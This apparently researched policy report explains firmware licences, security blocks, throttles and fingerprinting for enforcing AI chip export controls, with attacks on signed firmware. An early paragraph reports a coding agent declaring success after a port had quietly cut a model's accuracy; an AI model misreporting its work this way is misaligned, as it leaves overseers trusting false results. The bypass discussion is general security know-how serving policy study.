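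In June 2026, Chinese chips were running finished models well but struggling to train them, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows that much of the difficulty lies in software. It describes further training of the largest DeepSeek-V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C. With the published recipe, the training used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed. The team reorganised how the chips shared the work, rewrote slow routines and built an AI agent to optimise others. These changes raised the figure to 34.22%, which roughly tripled the training speed on the same hardware.

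AI agents can do a good part of the work of moving software from NVIDIA GPUs to other chips, but they need supervision. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten small research projects to Google's TPUs. Eight preserved the original project's main result or matched what its code did on a GPU. The agent cost between $2 and $23 a project, and a person had to step in 2.4 times on average. Of 70 attempts to run the programs, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In one case, a library handled the training signal differently on four chips, which lowered the model's accuracy from 86.53% to 84.89%, but the agent reported success.

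Translating individual routines has been harder for some models. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), 75.5% of GPT-5's translations from PyTorch to HIP compiled, but only 24.0% were correct. A much smaller model trained for the task got 34.0% right. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so an agent could probably do better today.

### Whom the labour would deter

Developers' dependence on CUDA gives defenders of driver rules a reasonable argument. Other makers' chips used to support new models months later than NVIDIA's, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Even in 2026, the Shenzhen team had to nearly triple the speed of its first version. If escaping a rule took comparable effort, many owners would obey it. A start-up with a few servers and customers waiting would rather pay for a licence than spend half a year rewriting software.

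But most of that effort comes from changing chips. An NVIDIA chip owner who wants to avoid a meter in cuBLAS can keep the chip, PyTorch and the driver, and replace only a few libraries. The defender's argument is stronger for a rule in the user-mode driver, which nearly all CUDA programs need and nobody has fully replaced.

Such a replacement would be a much larger expense, relative to the price of the chips, for an owner with few chips than for one with many. As a rough estimate, suppose that twenty engineers, at $300,000 a year each, need six months, for a total of $3 million. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a company with eight chips has spent $240,000 on them, and the engineers would cost more than twelve times as much. The 2,400 chips in the smuggling case that CNAS describes would cost $72 million, so the same work would add about 4%.

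A small company would be deterred only until someone shared replacement software. DeepSeek has published its replacement for cuBLAS, and tiny corp has published its drivers.

A few months of engineering is unlikely to deter a state-backed laboratory. DeepSeek, a private company, replaced cuBLAS to get reproducible results and has since helped to build the software for a different maker's chips. A laboratory with government money and a strategic reason to train a model could do at least as much. The rule might still delay it, which could help a government trying to slow a rival down. But the laboratory could do most of the work before the restricted chips arrived, using any NVIDIA GPU of the same generation.

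## A licence enforced in firmware, step by step

A usage licence is one of the simplest chip rules to enforce, because the chip only has to check whether it may run. Researchers at CNAS and the RAND Corporation outlined the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) then set out what the chip would have to do. Petrie wanted a version that makers could deliver within about a year as a firmware update to both new chips and those already sold. A later version with stronger hardware could use the same licences.

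### The contents of a licence

The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run (a clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits). The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can check a licence without contacting anyone. The owner cannot substitute another public key, because the maker's signature covers the whole firmware file.

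However, the chip maker could substitute one, or sign firmware that has no licence check. The scheme therefore depends on two private keys, the maker's and the regulator's, and anyone who stole either could defeat it. To reduce the risk from theft of the regulator's key, Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

Clock cycles are a crude measure of use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists alternatives such as arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off.

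Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 GHz, that lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. NVIDIA (2024) gives the H100 NVL, one version of its H100 card, a base speed of 1,080 MHz and a boost speed of 1,785 MHz. The licence would last 10.7 days at the base speed and 6.5 days at the boost speed. Slowing the chip makes the licence last longer but doesn't increase the total work the chip can do under it.

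If the chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 1.7 GHz, the licence allows at most 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A limit of 10²¹ operations, as in the earlier meter example, would correspond to about 1.7 licences. Real programs would perform fewer operations per licence, because the clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, which it often does.

### From power-on to halt

Suppose a chip has already used licence 41 and its owner now has licence 42. At power-on, the chip goes through secure boot and then looks for a usable licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has used, and sets a reasonable allowance (not negative, for example). It also checks the regulator's signature. If no licence passes, the chip requests one and does not compute anything.

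If licence 42 passes, the chip records its number in permanent memory before adding 10¹⁵ cycles to the chip's allowance. If the chip recorded a licence only after using it up, the owner could cut the power shortly before the end and use the same licence again.

The chip then works normally while a meter subtracts cycles from the allowance. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for licence 43. An owner who has stored the next licence in advance would barely notice the change.

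Petrie leaves the method of halting to the chip maker. On an NVIDIA GPU, the GSP could refuse to set up new channels, but that would not stop programs that already had one. Cutting the clock speed would slow running programs too. RAND's version reduces an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari, so 2,400 smuggled chips would do the work of 24.

The firmware also has to compare the meter with the allowance often enough, or a program might keep running past the limit. Petrie recommends tying this comparison to frequent operations that are hard to disable.

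Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The work would probably be simpler than building NVIDIA's mining limiter, which had to recognise one kind of program. The estimate is rough because it depends on details of chip architecture that makers don't publish.

### Why nobody has adopted it

As of early December 2026, no AI chip maker is publicly known to have adopted this design or a similar one. In April, Ansari rated on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development, and cited an earlier review that had found no working prototypes. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some customers to use a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location, but the tool does not license the chip's use.

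The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a system of paid licences that unlock certain chip functions. It shows that customers will accept a licence check in hardware they own, at least when buying extra features, but an AI chip that stops working without a government's permission is much harder to sell.

Petrie hoped that chipmakers would accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says a law or treaty would probably have to require licensing. The United States has no such requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would allow security mechanisms in firmware, but their purpose would be to detect diverted chips, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Ansari thinks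 the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because many countries would not accept chips that a foreign government could turn off.

The lack of adoption is therefore weak evidence about whether the design would work. Makers have had little reason to try it.

### Five hardware features

The design relies on secure boot, rollback protection, an identity the owner cannot alter, secure non-volatile memory and attestation. Petrie rates attestation as medium in importance and the other four as high.

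Without secure boot, an owner could delete the licence check from the firmware and load the modified version, as owners can already do with a rule in the kernel module.

Without rollback protection, the owner could avoid the licence check without modifying anything, by reinstalling firmware that NVIDIA has already signed for the H100 and that contains no check. A version counter prevents this, but only for versions below its current setting. Suppose version 12 has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, and version 13 fixes it. A chip whose counter is still set to 12 can run the flawed version indefinitely.

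The maker can set the counter on new chips in the factory. On chips already sold, the owner has to install the new firmware and raise the counter. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. None of these would persuade a smuggler who already has the chips to install the update.

The unalterable identity ties each licence to one chip. If owners could change it, they could give 2,400 chips the same identity and run them all on one licence. A chip without a built-in identity could generate a random one and store it in secure memory.

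The chip records which licences it has used in secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner cannot rewrite. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an older copy, as with a meter's total saved to disk. Having the chip sign the record wouldn't prevent this, because the older copy would also have a genuine signature.

Without attestation, a chip could still enforce its licence, but the regulator could not check remotely that an owner had installed the new firmware, raised the version counter and used the licences already issued.

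The chip also needs a meter that the owner cannot reset. Users can reset today's performance counters, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks or meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. This would make physical attacks harder, though Petrie concedes that firmware alone cannot prevent them. Later designs move more of the mechanism into hardware.

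### What is known about the H100

NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL describes a security device called the CEC, which checks the firmware stored on the card before the GPU is allowed to boot from it. The brief lists code authentication, rollback protection, key revocation and remote attestation among the CEC's functions. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that a key fused into the GPU establishes its identity, and that once the firmware is loaded, hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset.

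NVIDIA's documents therefore confirm that the H100 has some form of secure boot, rollback protection, fixed identity and attestation. Petrie infers that it also has secure memory. Rollback protection has to store the lowest permitted version where the owner cannot change it, so the H100 must have at least a little such memory.

That inference is sound, but it doesn't establish that licensing firmware could use the memory. Petrie notes that NVIDIA has not said how much of it is free. The memory may also be outside the GPU. According to the product brief, the CEC has its own addresses on the card's management bus, which suggests that it is a separate component. If the version number is stored in the CEC, firmware inside the GPU would need a protected way to write to that memory.

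It is also unclear which firmware the rollback protection covers. The brief mentions the firmware stored on the card, but the GSP's firmware is loaded from the host's disk. If NVIDIA put the licence check in the GSP, the GPU would also have to refuse older GSP files. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks confidential computing is meant to counter, but a customer could counter it by checking an attestation report, even if the chip accepted the old version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That might mean the hardware blocks the downgrade, or only that NVIDIA doesn't help customers who try it.

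The H100 seems to have most of the necessary parts, though they were built for a different purpose. Only NVIDIA knows whether a firmware update could connect them.

### How long a licence should last

Petrie proposes recording used licences in spare eFuses, which are bits that can't be reset once set. The simplest method is to set one new bit for each licence. An ordinary binary counter wouldn't work, because counting from 1 (01) to 2 (10) resets a bit to 0. O'Gara and colleagues consider using one bit per event practical only for rare events, such as licence activation.

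Petrie guesses that a chip might have "10s or 100s" of unused bits. If it has 100 and should work for five years (1,826 days), each licence has to last about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles at 1.7 GHz. With Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles, the chip would run out of bits after 681 days, less than two years.

| Free eFuse bits | Licence length for a five-year life | Clock cycles at 1.7 GHz |
|---|---|---|
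| 10 | 183 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 30 | 61 days | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 300 | 6 days | 8.9 × 10¹⁴ |

These figures assume the chip always stays powered on. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off, so every restart uses a new licence. If the owner restarted the chip once a month, the chip would need two 18-day licences each month, and 100 bits would last 50 months instead of 60. With month-long licences, 60 bits would be enough for 60 months.

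The chip could avoid this waste by saving its remaining allowance. O'Gara and colleagues explain that flash memory is too slow, and wears out too quickly, to record every change in a fast-moving count. The chip could instead save the count once an hour and use electricity stored in a capacitor to save it a last time when the power fails. It could also add a fixed amount to the recorded use at each restart, so the owner would gain nothing by cutting the power just before a save. Either way, the flash memory would need protection against rewriting.

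Longer licences save eFuse bits but weaken the regulator's control. Suppose the regulator lets owners keep three unused licences for each chip, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt their work. If an inspector finds chips missing and the regulator stops issuing licences, each missing chip can still run on its current licence and the three in reserve. It can run for at most 27 days with 6.8-day licences, 73 days with 18-day licences, and two years if the chip has only ten free bits.

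Owners could also stockpile licences. An owner who requested a licence every 18 days but ran the chip only half the time would have about ten spare licences after a year, enough for six months of continuous use. Petrie proposes issuing more licences only after an attestation report shows that the chip has used its earlier ones. Licences could also have an expiry date, but according to O'Gara and colleagues, the chip would then need a clock that tracks real time and that the owner cannot slow down.

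Petrie's fallback for chips without suitable memory is to tie each licence to a fresh random number that the chip generates at start-up. The chip then needs no record of old licences and no eFuse bits, and nobody can obtain a licence in advance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses fresh requests as its normal method. But a chip cannot start without a new licence, so if the regulator's servers failed, every chip that restarted would stay idle until they recovered.

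Fresh requests seem better for a cloud company with a reliable connection, because they solve both the eFuse and stockpiling problems. Numbered licences suit data centres that stay offline for security.

### Dividing the work between chip and host

A task can safely run on the host if an owner who interferes with it can only stop their own chip from working, but it has to stay in the chip if interfering would give the owner extra computing time.

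| Task | Where it belongs | What the owner could do by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the chip's identity | Chip | Use one licence on many chips |
| Checking the regulator's signature | Chip | Accept forged licences |
| Recording used licences | Chip | Use a licence again |
| Counting cycles | Chip | Keep the count below the limit |
| Halting | Chip | Continue after the licence runs out |
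| Carrying requests and licences | Host | Delay or lose them, and so idle the chip |
| Storing unused licences | Host | Delete them, or make copies that the chip will refuse |
| Displaying usage reports | Host | Change what the screen shows, but not what the chip has signed |

The regulator should check the chip's signature on each report and must not rely on the host's display. It should also send a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that the owner cannot reuse an old one.

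This division lets the scheme work offline. The owner of an isolated data centre could collect the chips' identities, email them to the regulator, and carry the licences back on a storage device. The regulator would need no connection to the chips and would learn nothing about the models running on them. In a data centre of 100,000 chips with 18-day licences, the host software would deliver about 5,500 licences a day, which is easy to automate.

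Honest owners still depend on the host to store and deliver licences. A fault in the delivery software could stop a training run, and so could an intruder who deleted stored licences. Owners would therefore want to protect this software, but the regulator wouldn't have to trust it.

Petrie would have a regulator decide whether to grant a licence, rather than the chip maker, because the maker might avoid refusing one for fear of bad publicity. The maker's existing servers could still distribute the licences that the regulator approved.

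### What the firmware cannot see

The licence works without any information about what the chip is computing. But many rules that governments might want depend on that information, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, or permission to run finished models but not train new ones.

Firmware could read how heavily a program uses the arithmetic units, how much data it moves to and from memory, and how much it exchanges with other chips. These readings are useful because training across many chips tends to produce steady, heavy use and regular bursts of communication. Ansari cites classifiers that used such measurements from individual servers and whole clusters to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

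That is good enough to help an inspector decide where to look, but not to stop chips automatically. At that accuracy, a data centre running 1,000 jobs a day would get about 50 wrong results daily. The tests also involved users who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well such classifiers work against users who are. O'Gara and colleagues expect evaders to add irrelevant calculations or divide their work among several data centres.

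A single chip can also measure only its own share of a job. The European Union's AI Act applies extra obligations to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At the peak speed assumed above, that many operations would take about 17,000 of Petrie's example licences, or 1,000 chips running for 17 weeks. Each chip would use 17 licences, the same number as in 17 weeks of unrelated small jobs. The regulator could add up the licences it had issued to one company, but it couldn't tell from the total how many models the company had trained.

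*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers firmware that permits only approved functions, for example by refusing training runs on more than 16 GPUs. It also considers approving each job in advance, but warns that a verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Approval would also have to keep up with constant code changes, which make it impractical for NVIDIA to sign every GPU routine too.

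Training and ordinary use are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text during training, which looks much like answering customers' questions. A rule that slowed only training would have to detect the smaller share of the work that changes the model.

A plain allowance avoids these difficulties. It applies equally to training, weather forecasting and calculations added as a disguise, because all of them use clock cycles. It also applies to a training run spread over several sites, since every chip needs a licence wherever it is. However, it restricts harmless work as much as dangerous work.

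Petrie's design would let a regulator judge the intended use before the chip starts. The regulator could ask applicants who they are, where the chips are and what they plan to do with them, and refuse a licence if the answers are unsatisfactory. An owner could still lie, and the firmware would not detect it. The regulator would need audits or inspections to find the lie, and could then refuse the next licence.

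## How well signed firmware has held, and proposals to go deeper

Petrie's licence works only if the chip refuses firmware that its maker has not signed. *FAARM* (2025) describes an attack that put malicious firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. The attack worked because nothing verified the firmware before it ran. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs do verify firmware, so an owner who wants to remove a rule has to find a mistake in the signed code, steal a signing key, extract a key from the device or physically tamper with the hardware.

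### What researchers have broken so far

Signed firmware can still contain mistakes, because a signature only shows who made it. In September 2025, CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) recorded that a misconfiguration in the start-up firmware of NVIDIA's Hopper servers could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access, in all versions up to 1.7.1. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* records the same kind of mistake in another component of these systems. The stated risk was only denial of service, which would not help someone evade a chip rule. But engineers use debugging access to inspect and change what a chip is doing, so a similar mistake could seriously weaken enforcement.

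NVIDIA has not made clear whether the hardware blocks downgrades. If it does, an updated server cannot return to the flawed versions, but an owner who wanted to use the flaw would not install the update.

NVIDIA also has a lot of firmware to secure. Each of its chipsets contains 10 to 40 small processors, according to *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, InfoconDB's listing for an NVIDIA talk at the DEF CON security conference. New flaws keep appearing in related products. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026) describes one in AMD's GPU firmware that could let an administrator of one virtual machine reach another's resources. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) listed a flaw in the system firmware of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, that might let a privileged attacker, such as the computer's owner, run code.

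A stolen signing key would be worse than most programming errors, because the thief could sign firmware that omits the rule, and every chip that trusts the key would accept it. No theft of NVIDIA's GPU firmware key is publicly known, but in early 2022 intruders published two expired NVIDIA certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to sign malware. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken proprietary information.

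A weak signature check can have much the same effect as a stolen key. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's server processors used an insecure method to verify microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious versions. AMD issued updates to fix the problem.

Researchers with physical access to chips have extracted device keys, though not from a GPU. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that obtained attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2025) replied that such physical attacks remained outside the intended scope of its protection, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

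TEE.fail also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because their confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the host's processor. It would therefore undermine a scheme in which a regulator licensed only approved virtual machines, but not one in which the GPU checks the licence itself.

The GPU's own key is harder to reach. Gu and colleagues report that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. But NVIDIA does not claim that the key would survive a sophisticated physical attack. Tee and Happel (2026) argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with specialised laboratory equipment might extract it.

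Interfering with hardware can also defeat safeguards whose code has no mistakes. In August 2026, University of Toronto researchers published GPUThor, an attack that disturbs the contents of GPU memory. On four Ampere workstation cards, it gave an ordinary program full control of the host even with error correction on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. NVIDIA had recommended error correction a year earlier to protect against a similar attack. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, and OSG (2026) passed the new guidance on to its security contacts. A chip's owner already controls the host, so they would gain nothing directly from GPUThor.

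None of these cases, as disclosed, let an owner remove a check from the firmware of an H100 or a newer data-centre GPU. This is some evidence that signed firmware holds up, but it has not been tested hard, because no usage licence exists for anyone to defeat and outsiders have trouble examining NVIDIA's closed firmware.

### The cost of one more chip

Someone who wants to free thousands of chips must pay to develop an attack and to apply it to each chip. If development costs *F*, each application costs *c*, and the owner has *n* chips, the cost per chip is *F*/*n* + *c*. For an attack that exploits a programming error and works on every chip, *c* is close to zero. For a laboratory attack, *c* includes skilled labour, time on expensive machines and the chips that the attack ruins.

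As an illustration, suppose that either kind of attack costs $5 million to develop and that chips cost $30,000 each. The laboratory attack also needs $10,000 of work on each chip and destroys one chip in four, so its total cost rises faster with the number of chips attacked.

| Attack | Extra cost per working chip, for 2,400 chips | For 24,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw shared by every chip | $2,083 | $208 |
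| Laboratory attack on each chip | $25,417 | $23,542 |

With ten times as many chips, the software attack costs a tenth as much per chip, while the laboratory attack's cost per chip barely changes. At one chip a day, a single laboratory would also need more than six and a half years to attack 2,400 chips.

Signed firmware held much longer on Microsoft's Xbox One than on Nintendo's Switch. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of the Switch's NVIDIA processor. It affected every Switch sold until then, no update could repair it, and hobbyists could exploit it at home. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that a researcher defeated the Xbox One's start-up code in 2026, after about 12 years, by interfering with the hardware. Microsoft cannot repair this with an update either, but the attack took custom equipment and a very large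 number of attempts.

Some physical attacks are cheap, however. TEE.fail uses an inexpensive device that its owner can reuse on one server after another. One extracted key might also work for many servers if the party checking the reports did not notice that they all came from one processor. Tying a licence to one chip's identity prevents this reuse of the key.

The main advantage of firmware over drivers is that rules in firmware cost more to bypass. A modified driver is cheap to make and works on any number of chips. To bypass a rule in signed firmware, the owner has to find a flaw that NVIDIA's engineers missed or pay to attack each chip separately. An exploit for a flaw shared by many chips would be as easy to copy as a modified driver, though NVIDIA could at least fix the flaw in new chips.

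### Thousands of locks on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes a design meant to make the physical attack harder. The firmware licence has a few critical points, such as the signature check, and an attacker who defeats one of them could unlock the whole chip. The newer design repeats the check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, placed among the circuits that do the chip's ordinary work.

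Each block requests its own licences, with a new random number each time. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which starts at zero at every power-on and falls by one for each operation the block permits. While the allowance is zero, the block stops some simple but essential function under its control, such as addition or data routing. If an owner disabled only a few blocks, the chip would still give wrong answers.

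Each block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks contain the regulator's public key but no secret key, so scanning the chip would not reveal anything that could be used to forge licences.

Repeating the blocks across the chip helps because every alteration risks damaging it. Suppose an attacker can disable one block without harm 99.9% of the time, and each attempt is independent. They would succeed on about 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but on only about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks. The attacker's real odds could be better, since they might be able to do without some parts of the chip.

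Petrie wants to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and assumes the main adversary is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, several times what a chip costs, so moderate expense would not deter it. The design has to make an attack on any given chip very unlikely to succeed.

Thousands of identical blocks would also share any design error, so a forged licence that worked on one would work on all of them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, with different signature algorithms and some blocks that use no cryptography. This would protect against a mistake in any one design, although some of the alternatives store secrets that an attacker could try to extract. Ansari points out another weakness, that the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no protective enclosure.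 Nobody is publicly known to have built a chip with these blocks, and Petrie's paper reports no simulation of one.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) instead propose putting the check in one well-protected place, a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip's work and compares it with agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware would reveal tampering and, in the stricter version, permanently disable the chip before an attacker could get past the rules. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work.

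In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the network, possibly in a modified network controller. The chip can exchange data with other chips only through this processor, so enforcing the rules does not require trusting the chip's own firmware. Guarantee processors on different chips could also exchange encrypted messages and add up the operations in a training run, which Petrie's firmware licence cannot do.

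The guarantee processor can accept new rules after the chip is sold, provided enough of the parties named in advance approve them. Petrie and Aarne hope it would add no more than 1% to 2% to the cost in typical cases, though they call this a rough guess.

One processor is easier to enclose and inspect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its communication had to pass through another processor. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use from outside the chip, but the full system is still only a design.

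### Slowing a chip by degrees

Both of these designs can stop a chip completely, which is a drastic response to a suspicion that may be wrong. Ma and Forzani, with colleagues at Princeton, propose a throttle that could slow AI work while leaving most other programs usable. Its circuits restrict on-chip memory in four ways. Three act on the L2 cache, which all the processing units share, by reducing its usable size, delaying requests to it or limiting how often it responds. The fourth limits how many parts of each processing unit's own smaller memory a program can use at once.

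The effect of each restriction depends on whether a language model is processing a prompt or writing an answer. Cutting the usable cache to one-eighth slowed prompt processing by 80% but answer writing by only 3%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly slowed prompt processing by 3% and answer writing by 80%. A controller would therefore need at least two of the restrictions to slow both stages of a complete service. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics programs, generally slowed much less, but one that relied on the smaller memory also lost speed when the circuits restricted that memory.

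The researchers tested these restrictions on a simulated NVIDIA A100. Each restriction needed at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible addition to a GPU. Even the slowest took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than 60 microseconds at the A100's speed. The tests covered only AI models answering prompts, so the results do not show how well the circuits would enforce a limit on training.

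An 80% slowdown is also a fairly mild penalty for smuggled chips. The 2,400 chips in the earlier smuggling case would still do the work of 480, compared with 24 under RAND's proposed limit of 1%. The circuits also need a trigger. Ma and Forzani leave that to other researchers, but require it to stay inside protected hardware or arrive with a valid cryptographic signature. A licensing scheme could then use the throttle as its penalty, but would still need a way to check licences.

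### Recognising a chip by its imperfections

A location check must confirm that the right chip is answering. Otherwise, an owner could extract the chip's key, put it in a decoy, and move the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy to another chip than a key is.

Their test makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, so the program records that order as a fingerprint. The verifier supplies a starting number that changes the race, so an old fingerprint can't be reused to answer a new request. Before sale, the verifier would record each chip's fingerprints for many starting numbers. Later, it would send one of these numbers, compare the returned fingerprint with its records and measure how long the response took.

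Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every GPU correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. These results are promising, but a real system would have to distinguish thousands or millions of chips. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, change temperature or are moved.

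A more serious problem for a location check is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the test just 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds. A signal can travel about 5,800 km through optical fibre in that time, so the owner could move the chip about 2,900 km further away without making the answer late. The test is also secure only if nobody can simulate a chip fast enough to produce its answers without having it. Tee and Happel say that confirming this would probably take several rounds of attempted attacks, and suggest using many different tests so that an owner could not prepare for all of them.

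Recording the fingerprints looks manageable. A weekly check for five years needs about 260 starting numbers. With eight recorded runs for each, as in the experiment, registering a chip would take about 1.7 hours. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies related timing measurements to consumer Blackwell cards, also without a vendor's key. It cautions that people can evade location checks based on signal delay.

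### How long new chips would take

Fingerprinting runs as software on existing GPUs. The other three proposals generally need new hardware, which is useful only once enough older chips are obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would stop being useful for frontier AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If makers started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for deployment.

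| Proposal | Weakness it answers | What exists | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | One physical attack can free a whole chip | A paper design | About four to eight years |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | Firmware can't see a whole training run or resist tampering | A design, and a prototype for measuring power | About four to eight years if built into chips; less if added to existing ones |
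| Memory throttling | Off-switches also stop harmless work | Simulation of an A100 | Probably similar, since it needs new circuits |
| GPU fingerprints | An owner may extract a stored key | Tests on 24 H200s | No new silicon, but chips need registering before sale |

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large data centres by 2027. No manufacturer has publicly committed to it, so an integrated version will almost certainly miss that date. Adding a guarantee processor to finished hardware would be quicker, but an owner could separate it from the chip more easily, so its enclosure would have to be better at preventing this.

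### The control as a target

A control that can stop every AI chip would attract people who want to misuse it. NVIDIA also makes this argument publicly against kill switches. A hostile government might want to shut down another country's data centres, and a criminal might demand a ransom for leaving them on. Petrie acknowledges this danger in the off-switch paper. An attacker might steal the licensing keys or destroy every copy of them. Destroying them would permanently disable all the chips, because the matching public keys are built into the circuit.

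Petrie responds by proposing that several parties would have to cooperate to issue a licence, as with the firmware licence. Each would keep its key in specially protected hardware, with encrypted backups in different places. Different batches of chips would use different keys, so that one theft would not affect them all.

These protections partly work against one another. If any six of nine keyholders can issue a licence, a thief needs six keys, but an attacker who destroys or blocks four can stop all licences. Backup keys reduce that danger but give thieves more places to look. Using separate keys for each batch helps more clearly, because it limits the damage from both theft and destruction.

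Buyers may also fear a hidden control. Petrie and Aarne would publish the guarantee processor's design so that outside experts could look for one, and would let no single party change the rules. They concede that integrating the system more deeply into a chip makes it harder to audit. For the off-switches, Petrie suggests dismantling a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. Ma and Forzani's throttle would make a false alarm less harmful because most other programs could continue, but whoever held the key to its trigger would still be a target.

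NVIDIA's firmware signing key is already a target, and anyone who stole it could sign a harmful update. But someone would still have to install that update on each machine. Chips that need regular licences stop working when they run out, so an attacker could disable them just by interrupting the supply of licences. Longer licences would give honest owners more time to restore that supply.

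## Tracking software now required of some chip buyers

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the main current attempt to support a chip rule with software that runs on the owner's server. It monitors data-centre GPUs and helps verify their identity and location, but it cannot stop the GPUs or slow them down.

### From an optional service to a requirement

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service that would show data-centre operators which GPUs were overheating, drawing too much power or starting to fail. The announcement did not mention smuggling, but NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The company would not elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling.

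NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available for free in May 2026. By early November, computing providers in Southeast Asia had to join it to become official NVIDIA partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPU capacity. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that its staff would continue to check chips at customers' sites.

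Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA gave no start date, no list of chip models and no consequence for companies that decline. NVIDIA also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside of audits, or whether a neocloud must enrol the GPUs it already owns. It did not give its total GPU sales, so nobody can work out what share of them the 100,000 GPUs covered by the tool represent.

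### What the agent reports and what the GPU signs

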